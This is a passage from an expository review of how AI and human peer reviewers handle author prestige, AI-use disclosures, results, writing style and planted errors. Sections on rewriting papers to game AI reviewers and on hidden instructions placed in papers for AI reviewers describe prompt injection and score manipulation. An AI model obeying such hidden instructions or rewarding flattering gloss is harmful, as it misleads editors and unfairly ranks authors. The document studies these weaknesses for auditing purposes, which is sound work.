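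AI reviewers may favour prestige less than human reviewers do. In the GPT-4o-mini test, a less prestigious university raised the odds of rejection by a factor of about 1.08, whereas a top university raised the odds of a positive review at WSDM by a factor of 1.58. But the *PNAS* papers had already passed peer review, so few were near the point of rejection, and the WSDM figure may be too high. A fair comparison would give human reviewers and models the same papers under the same names. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) came closer to the laureate experiment by replacing authors' names with those of three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI reviewers favour well-known authors.

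### What authors say about their use of AI

A reviewer can also learn something about a paper's authors without knowing their names. From 2027, ICLR requires authors to state in every submission how they used AI, so even an anonymous paper shows whether they did the work themselves. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* tested whether this statement affects the score.

Leysen and colleagues took 150 ICLR 2027 submissions and changed only the AI-use section. One version said the authors had used no AI. Others described help with writing, help with code, or broader research help, such as feedback on the design and analysis. An "agent" version said AI had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text while the authors reviewed each step. The most extreme version said AI had done everything, including developing the ideas. Three more copies of the agent version each named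 the AI used, as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

They based most of these versions on real statements. Of the 159 they could classify, 61 reported only writing help and 24 reported work by an agent. None said that the authors had used no AI.

Six AI reviewers, five of them language models, produced 23,652 reviews for about $1,380. The sixth, Jev, is a decision model that returns a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text. Each language model rated the papers both with and without first writing a review.

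Statements that AI helped with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's scores compared with the same papers under the no-AI statement. The average changes ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the margins of error rule out an average loss of more than about 0.2 points. The table gives the changes for the other two statements.

| Reviewer | Agent: rating alone | Agent: after a review | AI did everything: rating alone | AI did everything: after a review |
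|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11 | n/a | −2.42 | n/a |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

Every reviewer gave significantly lower ratings to papers described as done entirely by AI. The agent statement significantly lowered the ratings of Jev, Sonnet and Argon, but not those of Haiku, Flash or Pro. The penalty was usually smaller when the reviewer wrote a review before rating the paper, and it shrank most for Flash. Perhaps a model that has just described a paper's strengths and weaknesses is less influenced by a single sentence about the paper's origins.

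Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference to see how the agent penalty would affect decisions. One AI reviewer accepted the top 27.4% of papers, which was ICLR 2026's acceptance rate. They gave the agent statement to one accepted paper at a time, while every other paper still reported no AI use. Because a paper's rating can fall by chance in a repeat review, they also counted how many accepted papers fell below the cut-off when the same reviewer rated them again unchanged.

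Among Jev's accepted papers, the agent statement led to 13 percentage points more rejections than a repeat review did. When Argon and Sonnet gave only ratings, the increases were 16 and 18 points. When they wrote a review first, the increases were 8 and 10, and Sonnet's 10 was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. These estimates are rough. Sonnet's 18, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 33. Leysen and colleagues did not simulate the statement that AI had done everything.

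The agent statement's effect on rejections depends heavily on how finely the conference reads the scores. If the conference used Jev's average rating instead of its most likely one, the statement would raise the rejection rate by 77 percentage points instead of 13. The averages take 111 different values, and many papers are just above the cut-off, so a loss of 0.44 points drops most of them below it. The fineness of the scale may matter similarly with human reviewers. Sun and colleagues found that the link between authors' prestige and acceptance weakened when ICLR replaced its ten-option rating scale with a four-option one in 2020.

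If most authors admitted to using agents, the penalty would change fewer decisions, because a loss that every paper shares leaves the ranking alone.

The penalty may not be a bias, because the statement describes how the authors did the research, and a reviewer could reasonably doubt experiments that an AI ran. If such papers were worse on average, the formula for reasonable inference would justify a slightly lower score. Leysen and colleagues reply that doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence more closely, not to mark down a paper whose content is unchanged. They advise requiring the statement but hiding it from the AI reviewer. That seems sensible, since penalizing honesty would encourage authors to understate what the AI did.

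The study used only one wording for each kind of AI use, so the wording may explain some of the results. Among the statements that reported AI use, only the one saying AI had done everything didn't say the authors took responsibility for the paper. Reviewers may have objected partly to that omission. The test doesn't measure whether AI reviewers prefer AI-written prose, because the rest of each paper stayed the same.

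### When the reviewer is a program

In a paired-version test of an AI reviewer, the same model can review both versions of a paper. Reviews cost about six cents each in the AI-use study, so a conference could repeat the test whenever it changed its model or prompt. It should do so because the six reviewers in that study reacted very differently to the agent statement. An AI reviewer also doesn't choose its papers, so the bidding bias at WSDM and the uneven response to Smith's and Inoua's names can't arise.

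Repeating a test on the same papers cannot make up for testing too few of them. All 402,500 responses in the GPT-4o-mini study concern ten papers, so the study measures the effect on those ten very precisely but leaves its size on other papers uncertain. An auditor would learn more by collecting one or two reviews for each of several hundred papers.

A conference can also remove authors' names from the text an AI reviewer reads and check that they are gone, whereas it can only ask human reviewers not to look the names up. Blinding an AI reviewer also requires preventing it from looking them up. AAAI-26's system searched the web for earlier work, and such a search could turn up the authors' own preprint.

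Even then, the model's training data may have included information about the paper. GPT-4o-mini had no internet access, but it still correctly identified who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers from text without names. The journal published the papers after the model's training data ended, but earlier drafts and press coverage had already circulated. Howell and colleagues reworded the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer name the authors. This precaution is useful, but a model that can't produce a name may still associate a topic or style with a famous laboratory. The Qwen and Pixtral study also removed the reference lists, which hides self-citations but makes it harder for a reviewer to check whether a paper credits earlier work.

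At a double-blind conference, an auditor should therefore worry less about the title page than about whether the model can tell from the rest of the paper who wrote it. The auditor could test this by rewording the titles and abstracts of papers by both famous and unknown authors, then having the model score the anonymous originals and the reworded copies. Rewording might lower every score a little, but if it lowered the famous authors' scores more, the model had probably recognised their work and rewarded them for it.

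## Bias about findings and writing style

Hiding the authors' names cannot remove a bias that the paper's content or writing style triggers. A reviewer who dislikes a conclusion still has to read it to review the paper, and a conference can't hide an unfamiliar idea or a boastful tone.

Reviewers might prefer certain conclusions, such as those that support their own theory or show that a treatment works. They might prefer familiar ideas to unfamiliar ones, regardless of the results. They might also prefer a certain writing style, and so rate a confidently written paper above a cautious one that reports the same experiments. An auditor has to test for each bias separately, because a reviewer can have a strong bias of one kind and none of another.

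### Results that reviewers want to see

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist psychology journal to judge a short, invented study in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles. Behaviourists used rewards to change behaviour, but critics had recently argued that rewarding children for a task makes them lose interest once the rewards stop. Some reviewers saw results in which the rewards had raised the children's lasting interest. Others saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so that the rewards had lowered it. A third group saw no results.

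The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. The last row concerns a mistake Mahoney made by accident. The manuscript described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible.

| | Results supported behaviourism | Results contradicted it | No results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
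| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Reviewers who noticed the mistake | 25% | 71% | 36% |

All three groups read the same description of the methods. Each group had only 12 to 14 reviewers, and Mahoney inferred the reviewers' views from the journal they worked for. But the differences between welcome and unwelcome results in the last four rows are larger than chance would usually produce.

Some of this bias may be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that rewards do no harm, and that a study of this kind gets the right answer 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a study that agrees with the reviewer has a 97% chance of being right, and one that disagrees has a 31% chance, so the reviewer has good reason to doubt the second study's conclusion. But Mahoney's reviewers also marked down its methods, which they could read for themselves, even though the paper they liked had the same problem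 of using eight children, a number that doesn't divide evenly by three. If every reviewer in a field did this, mistaken beliefs in the field would be hard to discover.

*Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), summarises a larger trial by Emerson, Warme and colleagues. They sent reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a fabricated clinical trial, identical except that the treatment made a difference in one and not in the other. Of the 210 reviewers who replied, 97.3% of those with the positive version recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those with the no-difference version. Reviewers with the positive version also gave the identical methods section a higher score (8.24 against 7.53) and found about half as many of the errors that the researchers had planted (0.41 per reviewer against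 0.85).

These reviewers may have preferred the positive version simply because they found it more interesting or more useful, even if it didn't support a theory they favoured. The preference still does harm because it rewards flukes. If 20 teams test a useless drug at the usual 5% significance level, about one will find a benefit, and a journal that prefers positive results will publish that one.

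Studies of real submissions are less worrying. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed manuscripts submitted to *JAMA*, a leading medical journal. It found that, after adjusting for study quality and type, positive results had 1.30 times the odds of publication (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96), so the difference could be due to chance. Research on submissions to *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, one of the two journals in Emerson's trial, found no sign that editors favoured positive results.

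This contradicts the experiment less than it seems to. Authors who expect a bias against negative results may submit them only when the study is unusually good, which would hide the bias. The *JAMA* confidence interval is also wide enough to include a fairly large bias, and editors may have discounted their reviewers' enthusiasm for positive results.

A journal can deal with this bias by hiding the results instead of the names. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) announced a pilot at *BMC Psychology* in which editors and reviewers first judged a study's rationale and methods without knowing its results. A conference could do the same with an AI reviewer by first giving it the paper without the results. This would suit clinical trials better than machine learning papers, where good results are often the main argument for a method.

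Both trials would be easy to repeat on an AI reviewer. An auditor would write up an invented study, swap the results and have the model review each version many times. To copy Mahoney's design, the auditor would first have to prompt the model to predict the result, since nobody can infer that prediction from the journal it reviews for. The study has to be invented because the model's training data might include the true result of a real study, and the model could then correctly flag the altered version as suspect.

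### Unfamiliar ideas

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues studied how experts treat new ideas in grant proposals. They worked with an American medical school that was funding research on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without knowing who had written them.

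Evaluators gave higher scores to slightly novel proposals and penalized only the most novel ones. Boudreau and colleagues describe the effect as comparable in size to another they found, in which evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. The expertise effect accounted for 1.1 points of variation on a ten-point scale.

The researchers assigned evaluators at random, so they could show that expertise caused the harsher scores. They could not show the same for novelty, because nobody can make a proposal more novel without changing something else about it. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that the most novel proposals may really have had worse prospects. Either way, hiding the names didn't remove the pattern.

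An auditor of AI reviewers faces the same obstacle, since they can change what a paper claims about its novelty but not how novel it is. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) warns that a model scoring an abstract can detect a claim of originality without being able to verify it. Papers that seemed eccentric when they appeared and later proved important may not work as a test either, because a model trained since then has probably learned how they turned out.

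### Confident writing

Writing style is much easier to vary. For *Style over Substance?*, Claude Opus 5 rewrote each of 504 ICLR 2026 submissions in a confident and a cautious style, and was told not to change the scientific content. Six AI reviewers scored both versions, and all six favoured the confident one. The last two columns show how often a reviewer would have accepted only one of the two versions if acceptance required a score of 4.5 out of 10.

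| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Average scores (confident / cautious) | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 / 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 / 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 / 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 / 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
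| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 / 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 / 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Some of the changed verdicts are noise, especially for Gemini, whose scores varied most when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly. Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives confidence a net advantage of about 18 percentage points with Claude, 12 with GLM4.7, and 5 each with GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Gemma3 and Qwen3 VL rarely changed their verdicts because they scored nearly everything far above the cut-off.

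The reviewers seem to have penalized caution more than they rewarded confidence. The original papers contained 1.5 hedges, such as "may" or "appears", per thousand words. The confident versions contained 0.8 and the cautious ones 13.6, so the cautious versions were much further from normal writing. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions significantly lower than the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident versions significantly higher.

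A paper that hedges nine times as often as usual may also claim less. In one sample sentence, an experiment "preserving" a paper's content became one "seeking to preserve" it, which changes the claim slightly. The cautious versions also scored lower than the confident ones on an automatic check of factual consistency (0.895 against 0.965). The reviewers may therefore have responded partly to weaker claims. Even so, their response gives authors a bad incentive, since a conference should want them to admit what they are unsure of.

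The study also compared versions that resembled the English of native and non-native speakers, and none of the six reviewers significantly favoured either. The researchers checked whether the test could detect such a bias by telling three of the models to put substantial weight on style and running it again. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the other, Claude 4.3 times and Gemini 2.2 times, so the test could evidently detect this kind of bias. But both versions were grammatical, publishable English, so the original result is weaker evidence about how the reviewers treat papers with real mistakes in their English.

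Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, divided rhetoric into six features. They took 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, spread evenly across the range of human scores, and had two models rewrite each paper with more and with less of each feature. Five AI reviewers scored the rewrites. The table gives the average change in overall score from the original.

| Feature | More of it | Less of it | Gap |
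|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Sophisticated vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

How strongly a paper presented its evidence and novelty made a difference, but long words and elaborate sentences made almost none. The effect of emphasising evidence is close to the one in Emerson's trial, except that here the results stayed the same.

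Making the contributions more prominent raised scores, but making them less prominent also raised scores slightly. Part of the gain may therefore come from having a model rewrite the paper at all, which a test in only one direction would not have shown. Papers with low original scores also tended to score higher after rewriting, while those with high original scores tended to score lower. Chance alone would produce this pattern if the original scores were partly luck, so a test that uses only low-scoring papers can exaggerate the effect of rewriting.

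The rewriting may also have changed some of the content, because the models could reorganise text, tables and captions, and the automatic checks covered only things like citations, equations and code. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric.

### Do AI reviewers favour AI-written papers?

An AI reviewer with a taste for a certain style might prefer papers that another AI wrote. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for this in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate which texts a language model had helped to write. These are the average ratings at ICLR 2024 and 2025:

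| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews did not favour AI-assisted papers once the papers' quality was taken into account. Without that adjustment, AI-assisted reviews seemed to give AI-assisted papers an extra 0.38 points. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers of every kind, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak.

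This can happen even if a reviewer pays no attention to who or what wrote a paper. Suppose the reviewer moves every score 40% of the way towards 5.75. A 5.12 becomes a 5.37 and a 4.15 becomes a 4.79, almost exactly the pattern in the table. Sharma and colleagues found that reviews written entirely by a model compressed the scores even more, so much that they failed to distinguish good papers from bad.

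Their method recognises AI text by its resemblance to the output of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so it may miss text from other models. Most of the evidence also concerns people who used a model rather than AI reviewers working alone.

Other researchers have found that models favour AI text. Sharma and colleagues cite Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models rate their own text more highly, and Laurito and colleagues, who found that models prefer options that a model has described. Both studies concern tasks other than peer review.

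Baumann and colleagues had two GPT models rewrite 60 ICLR papers. Scores from GPT reviewers tended to rise more than scores from Claude. The researchers consider this consistent with models preferring their own text. But no Claude model rewrote any papers, so GPT reviewers' scores may rise more whichever model does the rewriting.

The experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues allows a fairer comparison. Under the standard instructions, GPT-5.5 raised its scores by 0.09 points for its own favourable rewrites and by 0.17 for those by Claude Opus 4.8. Averaged over all five reviewers, the gains were 0.08 and 0.19. GPT-5.5 therefore raised its scores more for the Claude rewrites, as the other reviewers generally did, and showed little sign of favouring its own prose. Authors may lose more by disclosing AI use than they gain from AI prose, given how AI reviewers treated papers described as entirely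 AI-made.

### Rewriting a paper to raise its score

Authors can exploit an AI reviewer's preferences by rewriting a paper without improving the research. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, a single automatic rewrite cost about 25 cents and raised scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The rewritten papers contained more emphatic words but also more hedges, so a modest amount of caution does not seem to lower scores. Some changes went beyond style and added interpretations that the papers' experiments did not support, for which a careful reviewer would have lowered the score.

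In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers, about 3.5% of the text. For the roughly 38% of papers whose ratings rose significantly, they report average gains of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini, also on a ten-point scale. If the other papers' ratings had stayed the same, the average gain across all papers would be about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT, similar to Baumann's figure.

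Luck explains some but not most of these successes. Li, Zhang and colleagues counted the best of three rewrites, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so chance would produce a success rate of 15% at most. The evidence is weaker for 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, on which they tried one kind of rewrite. Ratings rose significantly for four papers with Gemini but for only one with GPT, which is the number chance would produce.

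*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest average gain in scores. The study allowed changes throughout a paper but kept its data, figures, equations and numerical results fixed. On more than 500 preprints, scores from three AI reviewers rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and about three-quarters of the papers gained at least one point. Yang and colleagues chose papers with middling scores, so the results might differ for very weak or very strong papers.

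Authors could get much of that gain without trying to game the reviewer. On a smaller set of papers, an AI agent that simply revised the text raised Claude Sonnet 4's scores by 0.90 points, compared with 1.53 for revisions designed to please the reviewer. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gains were 0.55 and 1.02. When a paper's main weakness was a lack of experiments, rewriting stopped raising its score at around 5 to 5.5.

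People can also game human reviewers, for instance by colluding with them, but Baumann and colleagues point out that gaming one doesn't carry over to the rest. Rewrites aimed at one AI reviewer, however, often work on others. When Li, Zhang and colleagues switched to a different model or set of instructions, fewer papers gained, but those that did gained about as much as before.

If every author rewrote their papers this way, the gains would mostly cancel out in a ranking, but any author who didn't would rank lower. Baumann and colleagues also worry about the effect on scientific writing, because the rewritten papers in their experiment were 6.5% more similar to one another than the originals were.

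### Clarity or gloss?

Perhaps the rewritten papers deserved their higher scores. Conferences ask reviewers to rate clarity, and a reviewer who understands a paper better may be right to think more of it. Baumann and colleagues reply that their rewrites added no experiments and that no author checked them. That is true, but a rewrite can still explain the same evidence more clearly.

If the new abstracts raised scores by being clearer, the score for presentation should have risen most, but Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the scores for soundness and contribution rose more. The new abstracts were also no more fluent than the old ones, at least by an automatic measure. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a good abstract can help a reader see why an experiment supports a claim. But some of the successful abstracts exaggerated what the paper had shown, and a reviewer who read the rest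 of the paper should have marked them down.

The written criticisms show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues describe a paper whose score rose from 3 to 6 although it still tested the same five methods on the same two datasets. The AI reviewer first complained that there were only two datasets but later counted the choice of datasets as a strength. In 15.8% of the revision rounds that raised a score, the reviewer's criticisms became more severe. An area chair who read only the score would have thought the paper had improved.

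An auditor could separate clarity from polish by testing how well readers understand each version. One group would read the original and another the rewrite, and both would answer factual questions about what the researchers did, what they found and what remains uncertain. If the AI reviewer scores the rewrite higher but its readers answer no better, greater clarity is unlikely to explain the higher score. Experts who don't know which version they are reading could also score the papers, to show whether people would reward the same changes.

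A clearer but less flattering version, with plain explanations and the paper's limitations stated up front, would be even more informative. A reviewer that rewards clarity should score it at least as high as the original. If the reviewer scores it lower, it is rewarding flattering presentation, since both versions have the same limitations.

### Hidden instructions

Some authors have put instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, in text that a human reader would not normally see. Such text is easier to police than a persuasive abstract, because an honest author has no reason to include it. ICML and many other conferences forbid it and reject papers that contain it. Automatic scans can find it, as they did in the two papers caught at Agents4Science.

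Conferences also hide text in papers to catch reviewers who secretly have a model write their reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that a NeurIPS reviewer named Auer found hidden text in a submission, blamed the authors and initially rejected the paper. Auer withdrew the complaint after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it online. A conference that does this has to make sure that neither its scans nor its reviewers penalize authors for text the conference inserted.

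## Finding errors in papers

A reviewer may score a confidently written paper too highly and still notice a wrong calculation in it. Catching such mistakes is one of the main purposes of peer review, and researchers can test how well reviewers do it by inserting errors into papers.

### How a planted-error test works

The auditor first picks a paper believed to be sound, usually one that has already passed peer review. They change a passage to introduce an error, and record what the error is and where it appears. For example, if the researchers trained and tested a model on separate data, the auditor might change the passage to say that they used the same data for both. Reviewers then write reports on the altered paper, ideally without knowing about the change. Finally, someone checks each report against the auditor's notes and counts the errors it identifies. A vague complaint about weak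 experiments shouldn't count as identifying an error.

The detection rate is the share of planted errors that a reviewer reports. It means little by itself. If the auditor has made five of a paper's 100 statements false, a reviewer can get a perfect score by objecting to all 100. The auditor therefore also needs the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound passages that the reviewer calls mistaken.

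| Reviewer | Planted errors reported | Sound statements objected to | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to everything | 5 of 5 | 95 of 95 | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Fussy | 4 of 5 | 19 of 95 | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Selective | 4 of 5 | 2 of 95 | 80% | 2% | 67% |

The fussy reviewer and the selective reviewer find the same number of errors, but an area chair could rely on the selective one far more. Even so, a third of the selective reviewer's objections are wrong, because the paper contains many more sound statements than false ones.

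False alarms are harder to count than detections of planted errors. A published paper may contain real errors that nobody has noticed, so an expert has to check whether each objection to an unaltered passage is correct. An auditor can at least have the AI reviewer read the original paper. If it makes the same objection there, that objection doesn't count as detecting the planted error.

### What human reviewers miss

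In *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a manuscript describing an invented trial of a migraine drug, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. About 200 reviewers responded, and on average they found a third of the major errors. About 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

Fiona Godlee and colleagues published a similar trial in the same year. They added eight weaknesses to a paper that *The BMJ* had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, randomly varying whether the reviewers saw the authors' names and whether they had to sign their reports. The 221 who replied found an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the names nor requiring signatures affected how many they found.

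Sara Schroter and colleagues published a larger trial in 2008. They took three published clinical trials, removed the authors' names, added nine major errors and asked 607 reviewers to take part, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper and that the average number of major errors found ranged from 2.58 to 3.0. On the paper with the lowest average, the standard deviation was 1.9, so some reviewers must have found four or five errors while others found one or none.

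Schroter's team also gave some reviewers a short training course, which barely improved their detection of errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials of training, mentoring or feedback, with 616 reviewers in total, and found no effect on the quality of reports, although results varied considerably between trials. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* suggests that it may be too late to teach researchers by the time they start reviewing.

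These figures may understate what reviewers noticed. A reviewer who finds that a trial didn't really assign patients at random has enough reason to reject it, and may not list eight more faults. But this explanation doesn't apply to reviewers who recommended acceptance. In Baxt's trial, they found only 17% of the major errors, compared with 39% for those who recommended rejection.

At the tutorial by Khuong and colleagues, Shah described an experiment run at a leading machine learning conference with the cooperation of its chairs. The researchers wrote a paper and made three versions of it, each with a different major error in one of its main claimed contributions. Each version had only one planted error, located in the main text, so reviewers had no reason to stop early. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports that only one of the 79 human reviews identified the error. Shah warns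 that the result may not generalise. The experiment covers three errors in one paper, so it shows that nearly all reviewers can miss a serious flaw, but not how often they do.

### What AI reviewers find

GPT-4, an early model by current standards, read the same three versions. It consistently found one error, sometimes found another when the researchers steered it, and never found the third.

Biswas and colleagues built a much larger test for the AI reviewer they ran at AAAI-26. They had the language model GPT-5.4 make 783 separate changes to 120 papers from the previous year's conference. Some changes damaged a paper's story, meaning the problem it set out to solve and whether its evidence supported the main claim. Others made the presentation unclear, introduced technical mistakes or misrepresented how the work related to earlier research. Still others weakened the evaluations, such as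 by removing a needed comparison. Another model call judged whether each review had identified the specific error. It had to quote the passage that identified the error.

The table compares the full AAAI-26 system with a single prompt asking for a review. Two people independently judged a random sample of the planted errors, and the last column shows how many both considered worth raising in a review.

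| Kind of error | Found by a single prompt | Found by the full system | Worth raising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test with 713 errors inserted into papers accepted at ICML 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 listed a paper's main claims, then altered the text to undermine each one. Xi and colleagues discarded errors that the model rated too easy or could find again when told that the paper contained one. This filtering left 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's.

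Five models then read the papers and each named up to ten suspect passages. GPT-5 did best, naming the planted error in 39.1% of papers, followed by DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 (35.2%), Grok 4 (23.4%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (21.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (19.8%). GPT-5 came first even though the filter had put it and Gemini at a disadvantage on the errors they had written, by removing the ones they could find.

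The weakest results come from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, which planted 145 errors in 55 of its ICLR 2026 submissions. Each error contradicted something else in the same paper, so a careful reader could have found every one. For instance, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results reported 2.25. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when the prompt told them to check numbers and claims against the tables and figures.

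Brian and colleagues repeated Schroter's trial with 15 language models in October 2026. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that the models reviewed both the 2008 papers and newer clinical trials, published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Two models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the reports against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. Human reviewers had found about 27% of the errors. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the weakest model found 53%, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, rising to 99% in the newer papers. The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per paper.

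The new papers matter because a model could have read about the 2008 papers and their errors during training. Opus 5.5 did at least as well on the new papers, so memory of the old ones can't explain its success. It may still have learned from its training text which kinds of error to look for.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to human reviewers. Schroter's reviewers didn't know that the papers contained deliberate errors, and they may have stopped once they had found enough to reject a paper. Journals also rarely rely on one reviewer. If three reviewers each found 27% of the errors independently, they would together find 61%. That estimate is optimistic because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious faults, but it is still well below 96%. The best current models are clearly better at finding errors of this type than a typical panel of journal reviewers.

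### Why the results differ

Detection rates for AI reviewers range from 12% to 99%, so they can't all measure how good AI reviewers are at finding errors. Differences between models explain part of the range. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large are much weaker than Opus 5.5, and in Brian's trial the best of the 15 models found nearly twice as many errors as the worst in the same papers.

GPT-5 found 39% of the errors in *FLAWS*, while the AAAI-26 system, which ran on GPT-5, found 64% in its own test. How the errors were chosen probably explains much of this gap. For *FLAWS*, Xi and colleagues discarded any error that looked easy, while Biswas and colleagues, who tested the AAAI-26 system, kept every change that matched the original source text and still let the paper be turned into a PDF.

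Error detection also depends on the system built around the model. Checking one aspect of the paper at a time helped the AAAI-26 reviewer most with story errors, nearly doubling detection. It helped least with presentation and correctness, and a single prompt already found 61% of the correctness errors. The system also found some errors that it left out of its final reports. Its significance stage caught 53% of the significance errors, but only 45% appeared in the reports. An auditor who read only the reports would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the omitted errors.

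A small change in instructions can have a large effect, such as the rise from 12.1% to 22.2%. Xi and colleagues describe earlier work by Liu and Shah in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws in 13 short papers when asked for a general review, but did better when asked to look for errors. A conference that asks its AI reviewer to summarize, praise, criticize and score a paper in one go should expect it to miss more errors.

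Some kinds of error are also much harder for models to find than others, and the hard ones differ between models. In the test of Qwen and Pixtral, Pixtral caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims, such as a result described as significant with a p-value of 0.08, while Qwen caught between 17% and 28%. Pixtral also found 20 to 36% of the contradictory numbers, and Qwen found almost none. Neither model found any of the reversed trends, where accuracy fell according to the text but rose in the tables. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) likewise found that models' success varied with the type of error and the section it was in. Errors spread over several sections were easier to find when the system kept a record of the whole document.

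Clinical trials may suit AI reviewers especially well. Researchers have agreed on how to run a trial, so a reviewer can go through a list of questions about how patients were assigned to treatments, whether an ethics committee approved the study and how the researchers measured the effect. There is no such list for a machine learning paper that proposes a new method, and a reviewer has to understand the argument to see where it fails. The 96% is therefore not a good estimate of what share of errors Opus 5.5 would catch at NeurIPS.

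### False alarms and invented content

A reviewer can raise its detection rate by listing more faults. Xi and colleagues limited this by capping the list at ten passages, but its length still mattered. GPT-5 had the planted error among its top three passages in only 19.2% of papers, and half of its successes came from passages further down the list. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, extending the list from three passages to ten raised the detection rate by only four percentage points.

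The number of false alarms can also rise even when the share of supported criticisms barely changes. In Guo's comparison of two versions of Claude Opus, that share was only slightly lower for the newer version, but the newer version listed more than twice as many weaknesses. An author would therefore have to deal with four or five unsupported criticisms per paper instead of one or two.

At many journals, authors have to answer every point in a review. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) describes an AI review with more than 30 bullet points and argues that a long report that misses the main scientific issues is far worse than one that only asks for more work. At AAAI-26, authors didn't have to answer the AI report point by point, so false alarms were less of a burden there. But a false alarm that persuades an area chair can still get a sound paper rejected.

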